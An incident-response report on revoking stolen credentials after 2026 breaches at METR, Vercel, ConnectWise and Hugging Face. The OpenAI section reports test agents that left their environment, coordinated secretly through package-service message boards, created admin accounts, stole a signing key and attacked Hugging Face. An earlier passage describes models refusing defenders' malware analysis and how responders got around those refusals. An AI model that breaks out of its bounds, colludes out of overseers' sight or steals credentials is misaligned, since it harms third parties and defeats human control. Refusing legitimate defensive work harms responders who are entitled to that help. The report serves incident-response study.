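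Each party has information the others lack. The platform knows which credentials it stored, the issuer can see every use of them, and the customer knows which uses were its own. The parties also differ in their power to cancel the credentials.

| Who cancels | What the action can cover | What may keep working | Who may lose service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stored tokens whose issuers accept its revocation requests | Customers' API keys, as at Console | Everyone who uses the product |
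| Issuer | All its tokens for one product, or every key it can identify | Credentials from other issuers | Anyone whose software shares the cancelled key or account |
| Customer | Every credential it knows about | Connections its employees made without telling it | Its own systems that share the key |

Issuers can act on the most customers at once, but how easily they can do so depends partly on the type of credential. Under OAuth, Salesforce issues each token to a particular application, so it could block Drift without asking anyone which tokens were Drift's. An ordinary API key is not tied to an application in this way, so a model provider cannot tell from the key alone that the customer once saved a copy in Console.

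A platform that stores API keys should therefore be able to send each issuer a list of the affected keys within hours, and issuers should agree beforehand on how they will receive it. The issuer would have to check the list, because a mistake could cut off thousands of unaffected customers. Even with this check, the process would be much faster than waiting for each customer to read an e-mail, which some of DigiCert's customers never did.

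When revocation depends on the customer noticing a theft, it can take weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how a thief stole a model-provider key from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. The thief used the key for three weeks, at an average cost of almost $29,000 a day. METR's researchers often run very large numbers of requests, so the thief's usage looked much like theirs, and METR had no way to cap spending on keys that came with free credits. The thief had also planted a credential, so cancelling the provider key alone was not enough.

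METR (2026) afterwards added spending alerts to its keys where possible and worked to remove the "noise" alerts that distracted its staff. Calif, its security consultant, checked METR's findings and searched independently for further compromise. Spending alerts take little effort to add, but they work best for customers with steady usage. An organisation whose agents are idle one day and make a million requests the next needs a separate key for each project, so that it can see which project's usage has changed.

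The customer may also lack the records to investigate. *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers*, a TechCrunch report summarised by OODA Loop, describes a subscriber named De Swardt, who saw his usage rise from 45 to 55 per cent while he was doing no work. He asked Anthropic for an itemised list. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong but did not provide the list. It cancelled his sessions and tokens, suspended his paid account and refunded £44.49. This stopped the unexplained usage but left him without his paid service, and he still did not know what had caused the usage.

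Revocations by another party can cause outages in unexpected places. If a customer saved in Console the same key that runs its public website, cancelling the key also takes the website down. Google suspended whole projects, which can contain services other than the one the thief used. Issuers need a quick way to let legitimate customers back in, as OpenAI's work to restore access after the OpenCode breach illustrates. Giving Console its own restricted key, as Safeguard advises, would have confined the disruption to Console.

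Safeguard also told customers to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones. That makes sense if creating them takes a few minutes. Waiting until every program uses the new key is harder to justify when a thief may already have the old one. Each hour of waiting would cost about $1,200 at the rate of spending in the METR theft. After revoking a key, the customer should try using it to confirm that the provider rejects it. This test, also on Safeguard's list, catches the common mistake of deleting a key from one program and assuming that the provider has cancelled it.

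### Organisations missing from the customer list

An organisation can be exposed through a platform it has never bought. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed such a breach in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes Context.ai, the maker of an AI office suite, as saying that Vercel was not its customer. But at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. An intruder stole tokens from Context.ai, used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and then obtained some of Vercel's customers' credentials.

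Context.ai might have had the employee's e-mail address, but it had no business contact at Vercel to warn. Context.ai learned of the intrusion partly from Vercel. Google could more easily find exposed organisations, because it had issued the tokens and could see which accounts had approved the application. Vercel published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could look for it in their tenants.

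A platform's plan should therefore have the issuer notify the administrators of every tenant that has approved the application, whether or not they appear on the platform's customer list. Organisations can reduce the risk by requiring an administrator's approval before an employee connects an outside AI tool. Vercel's settings had let the employee grant the broad permissions without it.

### When models refuse to help responders

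OpenCode's staff tried to use AI models to analyse the malicious code from the attack, but the models refused. Co-founder Dax Raad said the code had triggered the models' safety filters. Infobae reports that the team solved this by joining Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified users less restrictive models for defensive security work.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had run into the same obstacle in July while responding to an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work, according to Fortune (2026). It then switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open, meaning users can run it without going through the developer's service.

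These refusals are hard to prevent by rewording a request, because someone investigating malicious code and someone trying to improve it may send a model the same file and question. The provider needs to verify who is asking, and a company under attack does not have time to wait. Neither company has said how many hours it lost, but a plan can avoid most of the delay by arranging access beforehand.

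The operator should apply to a provider's programme for verified defenders before an incident and register everyone who may be on duty. It should also keep an open model ready on machines it controls. The open model may be less capable and may also refuse some requests, so staff should test both options on malicious code from an old incident. If the evidence contains customers' keys, investigators can use the open model to analyse it without sending those keys to another company.

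Responders must also keep their own access after the keys are revoked. Raad said that attackers tried to get into OpenCode's systems continuously for 48 hours and that his team kept defensive agents running throughout. Agents that use a key from the compromised store stop working when someone revokes it, so defensive agents need a separate account with the provider and a spending limit high enough for several days of continuous work.

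## One stolen application identity at ConnectWise, October 2026

In October 2026, intruders stole credentials from ConnectWise, an American maker of IT management software. The credentials belonged to ConnectWise's own applications, so it could cancel them for every customer at once. Salesloft and OpenCode had held credentials issued by other companies and had to ask their customers to cancel them. ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credentials about two days after the first known sign-in. By then the intruders had planted other credentials in at least two customers' tenants, where ConnectWise could neither see nor remove them.

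### One credential for every customer

ConnectWise acquired Cloud Backup, the product at the centre of the breach, when it bought SkyKick in 2024. Cloud Backup copies a customer's e-mail, files and Teams chats from Microsoft 365 so that it can restore them after accidental deletion or a ransomware attack. Most of ConnectWise's buyers are managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for smaller companies. More than 100,000 of them use ConnectWise's platform, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, and each may have dozens or hundreds of clients.

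Cloud Backup is ordinary software, and the AI agents in this case were the attackers' tools. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes it as a security-testing framework whose AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion once a person has set the goal. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes that Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such theft.

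To back up a tenant, the software needs standing permission to enter it. As with an agent template, an administrator at the customer approves the software once, and it then signs in through a local account with no person present. Justin Kohler of the security firm SpecterOps explained to Infosecurity Magazine that multi-factor authentication gives no protection here because there is no user or device to challenge. The permissions covered mail, files and chats, and Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that they also let the software change the customer's directory of users and groups.

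Each customer had its own local account for Cloud Backup, but all the accounts relied on one credential that ConnectWise held. A customer that approved the application told Entra ID to trust whoever presented that credential. Huntress, a security firm that monitors smaller companies, warned that the credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application (iTnews, 2026). An AI vendor whose agents all sign in through one Microsoft template has the same exposure.

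### Two days from first sign-in to shutdown

ConnectWise began cutting off Cloud Backup at about 05:00 UTC on 17 October and disabled seven application identities at 07:00, according to the company notices collected in its *Latest Advisories* (2026). The seven were the backup software, the company's Cloud Management product and five applications belonging to that product. Press reports give one or the other of these times for the shutdown.

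In this timeline the sign-in times come from Huntress and the rest from ConnectWise.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time since first known sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October, 06:13 | Intruders start signing in to customers' tenants as the backup software | 0 |
| 15 October, 08:34 | The sweep ends | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 16 October, 17:47 | ConnectWise publishes its first notice | 35 hours 34 minutes |
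| 17 October, 05:01 | ConnectWise announces that it is shutting off Cloud Backup's access | 46 hours 48 minutes |
| 17 October, 07:00 | ConnectWise disables the seven application identities | 48 hours 47 minutes |
| 18 October, 01:00 | ConnectWise publishes a full guide to checking a tenant | 66 hours 47 minutes |
| 28 October, 16:00 | ConnectWise starts restoring backups through a new application | 13 days |
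| 19 November, 19:20 | ConnectWise reports that restoration is complete | 35 days |

The fairest measure of the response is 48 hours 47 minutes, because the intruders had other identities besides Cloud Backup. Microsoft saw them use four application credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The most clearly hostile change that Huntress found came from a Cloud Management application, which kept its access until 07:00. This figure is still slightly too short, because that change was made some hours before the main sweep.

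It is less clear how long ConnectWise knew about the problem before acting, because sources give different detection dates. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* gives 16 October and Help Net Security gives the 15th, but ConnectWise now gives the 14th in its Q&A. If the 14th is right, and the company means UTC, it knew of a problem before the sweep began and took at least 53 hours to shut the applications off. In that case, a prompt shutdown would have prevented the whole sweep. If it learned only after 08:34 on the 15th, even an instant shutdown would have been too late to prevent the sweep, though it would have stopped the intruders from returning with the same credentials. ConnectWise has not explained what it found on the 14th.

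ConnectWise wrote in its first notice, 11 hours before the shutdown, that containment measures were in place, although Cloud Backup still had its access. A customer who read that could reasonably have left the application running overnight. In its next notice, at 05:01, ConnectWise told customers to search their logs for Cloud Backup only. It listed all seven applications 20 hours later. Anyone who searched only for Cloud Backup would have missed the Cloud Management application, much as Drift's customers replaced only their Salesforce token.

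ConnectWise also suspended Cloud Management and SaaS Security, a monitoring product, because both connect to Cloud Backup. ITPro puts the suspension about eight hours after the 05:00 shutdown, but it first appears in ConnectWise's notice of 01:00 on 18 October. The company called it a precaution, which is too mild a word for Cloud Management, given what Huntress had seen one of that product's applications do.

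### What the tenant counts measure

Several numbers circulated during the incident, and none of them is a count of customers who lost data.

| Tenants | What the number measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins that Huntress had confirmed by 19:00 UTC on 16 October | Tenants that Huntress does not monitor |
| Nearly 1,000 | Sign-in activity from the intruders' address, in a later search by Huntress | How many were real openings, since most had no successful sign-in |
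| Over 300 | The part of that group where a sign-in succeeded | What the intruders did once inside |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants where Microsoft saw the intruders attempt to sign in | How many attempts succeeded |

The figure of 162 is the most reliable, but it is a minimum. Microsoft's count is larger because Microsoft runs the sign-in service and could see far more tenants than Huntress, but that count also includes failed attempts. Some attempts could not succeed because the organisation had never approved ConnectWise's application. Huntress found such failures among 16 organisations, in fields such as national security and critical minerals, that the intruders tried on the same day.

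Cybernews treated the 300 successful sign-ins as 300 break-ins, which is fair in that the intruders obtained working access. But Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not mean that anyone took data, and it has not said how many customers the group compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). Huntress examined one tenant in detail and found no sign that the intruders had opened e-mail or files. This is weak evidence that they read nothing, because Microsoft does not record every kind of read by an application.

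Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against the 2,250 tenants, but Tom's Hardware ties that rate to the peak of an earlier password-guessing campaign, on 11 October, in which every guess failed. With the stolen credentials, the intruders made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or over 50 a minute, which is still much faster than any team could phone the affected customers.

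Legitimate activity can also inflate a count. In roughly 50 of the organisations Huntress monitors, Cloud Management applications had given themselves administrator roles. Huntress thinks ConnectWise's own automation probably did this, because the software signature matched, but ConnectWise had not confirmed it, according to Help Net Security. A vendor should have a description ready to send out of what its software or agents normally do in a customer's tenant. Without one, responders in 50 organisations may spend their first day investigating the product's usual behaviour.

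The stolen credential worked in every tenant where an administrator had approved the application. All of those tenants need checking, including those of customers who stopped using the product years ago, but no published figure shows how many there are.

### What survived the shutdown

ConnectWise warned that tokens issued before the shutdown might still work until they expired. Microsoft's tokens usually last at most 90 minutes, so one issued just before 07:00 could have worked until about 08:30 and then expired without anyone having to act.

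The planted credentials were a much longer-lasting problem. In one tenant, the Cloud Management application for Microsoft Teams made itself a global administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials to two other applications the customer trusted. One was a management tool used by the customer's IT provider, and the other was Huntress's own security product. Both credentials were valid until 2028, at least 14 months after ConnectWise's shutdown, and neither depended on anything ConnectWise had cancelled.

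Huntress found and removed the rogue credential hidden in its own application, iTnews reports. Few customers would have thought to look there, because administrators have every reason to leave security software on and trust it during an intrusion.

Huntress later described two compromised tenants, in a passage quoted by ITPro, where the intruders followed the same procedure but chose different applications. Microsoft found changes to credentials, roles and groups in "multiple customer environments". It also said that the group had gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, but this covers the whole ARTEX campaign, including targets with no connection to ConnectWise. The number of ConnectWise customers with planted credentials is therefore unknown and could be a handful. Customers can't tell from the published numbers whether they are affected.

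### A vendor that could not see its customers' tenants

ConnectWise told customers that it could not determine whether any particular tenant had been compromised, because it had no access to their audit and activity logs. Its software could read customers' mail, but that permission did not cover security logs, and ConnectWise lost its other access when it disabled its applications. It could cancel its own credentials, but customers had to cancel any others that the intruders had created.

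Microsoft could see sign-ins across all tenants. Otherwise, only a customer's administrators, its IT provider, and any security firm already monitoring its tenant could inspect that tenant. ConnectWise published a guide for them and ran webinars on it every two hours. It also asked resellers and distributors to pass the instructions on to whoever ran each tenant, because it often sold through them and had no direct contact with the customer.

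The review had to go well beyond ConnectWise's seven applications. Administrators had to look for:

- new credentials on any application in the tenant
- new administrator roles, application owners and approvals of permissions
- changes to sign-in policies
- rules that forward or hide e-mail, and new rights to open other people's mailboxes

They also had to check the log of sign-ins by applications. Microsoft lists these separately from sign-ins by people, so an administrator who checked only the default view would have found nothing wrong.

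The logs were also expiring. Microsoft normally keeps these records for seven days in free tenants and 30 days in most paid ones, and paying for an upgrade does not restore expired records. In a free tenant, the record of the first sign-ins on 15 October would have expired on 22 October, about four days after ConnectWise published its full guide and almost a week before backups returned on 28 October.

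Suppose an IT provider looks after 100 tenants, and each tenant takes two hours to review fully and ten minutes to download logs from. One person would need 25 working days for the reviews but only about two for the downloads. The provider should therefore disable the applications everywhere, then download every tenant's logs before reading any of them. ConnectWise's guide supports this order for each tenant. In it, the company told customers to save records promptly but not to delay urgent containment while waiting for a download.

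ConnectWise and Huntress both told customers to disable the applications, not delete them. Disabling preserves the evidence, as it does with agent templates, and deletion would not remove a credential planted on another application. ConnectWise had already disabled the applications centrally, but it also asked customers to check the setting in their own tenants. Because customers control the local setting, a customer that had disabled an application there would stay protected even if the intruders still had access to ConnectWise's systems and turned it back on.

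### The cost of stopping, and the way back

The shutdown stopped every scheduled backup and every restore. Customers could not open their archives, although ConnectWise said that these remained encrypted and that it had no indication that anyone had compromised them. For eleven and a half days, from 05:01 on 17 October to 16:00 on 28 October, a customer that deleted a folder by mistake or suffered a ransomware attack could not recover its data through Cloud Backup. SaaS Security customers also lost its alerts while an intruder might have been inside their tenants. The shutdown was probably worth this disruption, since the credentials opened live mailboxes in every tenant, but the affected customers had no say in the decision.

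ConnectWise reset every account and credential in the affected environment on 19 October. It began bringing customers back on 28 October, two days later than planned. It restored backup and restore functions first, then customers' access to the portal, then reporting. It left most notifications until last to avoid a flood of misleading alerts, so in the meantime customers could not rely on alerts to learn that a backup had failed.

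Service did not return automatically. An administrator for each tenant had to sign in to ConnectWise's portal, after resetting the password if the account used one, and approve a new application called ConnectWise Cloud Backup for M365. The old applications stayed disabled. The administrator then had to confirm that a new backup had finished, because ConnectWise warned that approval alone did not prove backups were running. Changes customers made to their data between the last old backup and the first new one may be missing from the archive. On 19 November, ConnectWise declared restoration complete but was still asking customers to reconnect, and the gap was still growing in any tenant whose administrator had not read the instructions.

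The new application has no stored secret to steal. ConnectWise's systems prove their identity through a trust relationship with Entra ID and receive short-lived tokens. ConnectWise has not said how the intruders obtained the old credentials, so customers cannot check that it found the way in and closed it, but they can see that the same kind of theft would no longer work. The change does not reduce the application's access. Someone who took control of the systems that Entra ID now trusts could still request tokens for every tenant that has approved the new application.

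### When revocation is complete

ConnectWise did not include the security review in its required steps for reconnecting. The company repeated that reconnecting did not replace the review, but a customer could skip it, approve the new application and have its backups running again with a planted credential still in place. In early November ConnectWise asked resellers to track which tenants had reconnected and verified their backups, but not which had been searched for intruders.

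A better test of success would be whether someone who can see inside each tenant has checked it for residual access and planted credentials, and removed any they found. The vendor can't do this alone, but it can list every tenant that approved the application and mark each one as reviewed, not yet reviewed or unreachable. ConnectWise's guide already told administrators to record how far back each tenant's logs went, what they found and removed, and which questions remained open. A short confirmation based on that record would be enough for the vendor's list.

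Requiring the review before reconnecting would raise the completion rate, but it would also leave small companies without backups while they looked for someone qualified to do it. A reasonable compromise is to resume backups and keep the tenant on the list of open reviews. Requiring the review first would be easier to justify for an AI agent that can send payments or change accounts.

ConnectWise acknowledged that a clean search cannot rule out activity that the logs never captured. Planted credentials are easier to find than past reading of e-mail because they have to remain in the tenant to be useful. Even after the logs have expired, an administrator can list every credential on every application and ask each application's owner to account for them. The dates on a credential do not establish when someone added it, so the administrator has to check it against a list of approved credentials.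 If the owner cannot explain a credential, the administrator should save the evidence and then remove the credential.

Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* proposes rehearsing this before an incident. The customer would disconnect a supplier, then use its own logs and real access attempts to test whether old tokens, new credentials and administrator roles still work. The article reports no results from such a drill, but the idea is sound, and testing the customer's side avoids the main weakness of the certificate industry's simulations. The organiser could also plant a harmless credential beforehand on an application unrelated to the supplier. Reviewers who check only the supplier's own applications will not find it.

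## OpenAI's shutdown of evaluations and models, July 2026

In July 2026, three months before attackers used AI agents in the ConnectWise breach, OpenAI had to shut down some of its own agents. It was testing them when they left their intended environment and entered the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. They took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI was in an easier position than DigiCert or ConnectWise. It owned the agents, the models, the tests and the servers, so it could cancel nearly everything without asking customers. OpenAI still took ten days from the 19 July alert to shut down the last version of the main model that it has reported finding.

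The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation suite that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. An evaluation suite consists of the tasks, answer keys, test environments and scoring programs used to test an agent. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents got their software packages from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted itself, and many agents signed in with the same credential.

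| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to the evaluation and let it continue | The evaluation and the agents' administrator access |
| 5 July | Took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials | The model and what it had learned in training |
| 7 July | Restarted cyber evaluations | The same model, with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | Other work using the same models |
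| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym everywhere and cut network access | Other work using the same models |
| 23 July | Reported the research model's whole family shut down | At least one saved version |
| 25 July | Stopped training and use of the model and its derivatives | The same saved version |
| 29 July | Found and shut down that version | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

### The alert that stopped nothing

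On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not published its employees' reasons for this decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, and that omission matters most here. The staff may have thought that scanning was normal for agents taking a hacking test. But the test accounted only for the scanning, and did not permit the agents to message each other or to use a package service as a route through the network.

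With a written threshold, the on-call staff would not have had to make this judgement. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, such as scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls. Each should trigger a set response, in which staff isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. Under that rule, the scan alone would have paused the run, and responders would then have had a good chance of finding the two administrator accounts that agents had created in Artifactory the evening before.

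A pause would also have been less disruptive than ConnectWise's suspension of its customers' backups, because nobody outside OpenAI depended on an ExploitGym run. It would have caused a delay, which seems to have mattered a great deal to the company. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times article, describes e-mails in which two employees warned executives, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the article, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw messages, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously.

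OpenAI also had an earlier warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this and the June alert among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If the on-call staff could have checked such a log on 27 June, they would have known that agents had crossed the same boundary a month earlier.

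### Revocation on 5 July and restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories (stores of files within the service) and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

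A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online. They also had a new message board by that afternoon.

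The responders had repaired Artifactory but left the agents largely unchanged. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that the more serious kind of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind it. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the old messages but could not remove behaviour the model had already learned, and agents running that model set up the new board. Before a restart, the operator therefore has to check whether the model itself has changed since the problem began.

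OpenAI says that on 5 July the existence of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. This is hard to reconcile with the June alert, because its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing how its working practices shaped the response. It would have helped to require whoever approves a restart to first read every recent report about the same service or evaluation, including those that staff closed without action.

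Another clue came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. OpenAI has not said who made them or whether anyone noticed. A responder could take failed attempts as proof that the repair works, but if agents made them, they also show that the agents are still trying, which is a reason to delay the restart or at least watch it closely.

In the most serious criticism of this period, Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted by IANS, argues that the security team knew agents had exploited Artifactory yet did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI responds that the agents found a separate flaw that nobody knew about. That is a fair defence for not blocking the new route, but it does not explain why nobody was watching the service that agents had just taken over.

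The restart on 7 July probably did more damage than the decision of 27 June. Stopping the evaluation in June would have ended the agents' administrator access about eight days sooner, but the agents could still have found the new flaw if OpenAI had then made the same quick repair and restarted the same model. A better restart would have begun with a few closely watched agents and a named person ready to stop them, though a small group might have taken longer to find the way out.

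### Hugging Face's containment

Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was dealing with. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. AI software that sorts the company's security alerts connected the signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

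Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists the company's steps to contain the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to rotate their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

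None of these steps depended on identifying the attacker. Hugging Face also published before it had finished checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, which compares well with Salesloft's narrow first notice. The precautionary rotation was sensible because the agents had copied credentials from many places, and a list of confirmed thefts would probably have been incomplete.

Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but not shut them down, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. After 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and worked there until 19 July.

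### Five and a half hours on 19 July

A monitoring tool detected unusual activity by Artifactory's internal identities and raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier, but had no reason yet to connect the new activity with Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | 0 |
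| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete that administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

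OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If responders had received the alert immediately on 19 July and followed that rule, the pause would have begun at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders whose tools' credentials are exposed should replace them early, because an intruder who holds them may be able to interfere with the investigation.

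In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards. They also shut down six groups of containers (isolated programs) that the agents had started. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut off the test environments' outbound network access and required a stronger type of isolation for all of them. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

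Blocking the whole evaluation was the right choice because so many agents had joined in. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Checking agents one by one while they were still running would have given the unchecked agents time to act. It would also have missed any agent that had read the messages without posting.

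### How matching credentials joined the two investigations

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Three days later, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face while examining files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and the company replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and describes it as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

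Two matching credentials were strong evidence, but many thieves could have copied the same ones. Hugging Face's records also contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where OpenAI had found the files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this publicly on 21 July.

The match depended on responders preserving the files before removing them from public view. Deleting everything in the account would have stopped that leak, but the evidence of a larger leak would have been lost.

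The companies might have found the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical evidence in their first conversation. Hugging Face's public notice gave no server or account names that OpenAI could have searched for in its own logs. Publishing a server's name can point to a company that is itself a victim, but the two sides can exchange such details privately. For credentials, each side can send a one-way fingerprint, which shows whether two secrets match without revealing either. A company that tests hacking agents should search its logs for such details whenever an outside organisation reports an intrusion by AI agents, even if it has no internal alert.

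### The signing key that still worked

Agents stole Artifactory's signing key at 08:46 UTC on 13 July and used it to make themselves an administrator token. OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials eight days earlier, so that revocation could not have covered the theft. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft at the time, and the key stayed valid.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found the stolen key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. Earlier agents had left it there with the code for making tokens. The new agents made a fresh administrator token, which Artifactory accepted, and deleting administrator accounts would not have stopped them.

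These agents ran an internal model from the same family as OpenAI's then unreleased Astra, not the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had shut down only the model it blamed for the first intrusion, this second route would have stayed open. Both groups of agents used the same evaluation environment, where agents could pass on stolen keys without running at the same time.

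After any administrator-level compromise of a service that signs tokens, the operator should assume that the intruder has the signing key and replace it. That works only once somebody has noticed the compromise. To detect an unnoticed theft, the operator can compare each administrator token in use with the issuer's record of issued tokens, because a forged token has no matching record. The operator can also replace the key on a schedule. With daily replacement, the key stolen on 13 July would have been useless by the next day, as long as Artifactory stopped accepting the old key.

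Daily replacement would be too disruptive for a service with thousands of customers, but it is easier to accept in a test environment, where most work lasts hours and can be restarted.

Deleting the copy of the key in Artifactory's storage would not have been enough either, because OpenAI found that agents had also sent the key to an external site. OpenAI has not said when it replaced the key. Cutting the test environments off from Artifactory on 20 July at least kept agents there from using it. Responders should also search shared storage for keys, messages and scripts before new agents start work, because those agents may build on anything left behind.

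### The checkpoint missing from the shutdown

OpenAI also used the model in other research, so stopping the evaluation did not take it out of use. By 23 July staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the research model and its derivatives. It has not explained what was left to stop after the shutdown reported two days earlier, but it was most likely work on the derivatives.

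On 29 July OpenAI found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shut it down. It describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why staff missed it, since a search for busy models would not find it. The checkpoint was still a risk despite its low use, because a single agent working from it could have repeated the same behaviour.

In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The statement may have been accurate for the version that took part in the incident, but readers would have assumed that nothing closely related was still running.

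Model families are hard to count. A training run that saves one checkpoint a day for four weeks produces 28. Researchers may copy some of these, train a few further for other projects, or use one to teach another model. A plan therefore needs a record of each checkpoint's parent, made when the checkpoint is saved. The system that loads models can then refuse every descendant of a suspect model, including those nobody has listed by hand. Responders should then try to start a blocked checkpoint to confirm that the system refuses it.

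OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. Keeping the weights instead of deleting them lets investigators still test the model, but someone has to guard the weights for as long as they exist.

### The revised response plan

OpenAI already had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, triage, investigation and external reporting. In August the company announced that it would add a protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

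The protocol will set severity levels, each with its own response. Behaviours that may trigger a response include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also establish who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI was still developing the severity levels when it announced the plan, and it has not published the names or job titles of the people who will make these decisions.

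OpenAI's most concrete change is a 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts from its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule staff need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop.

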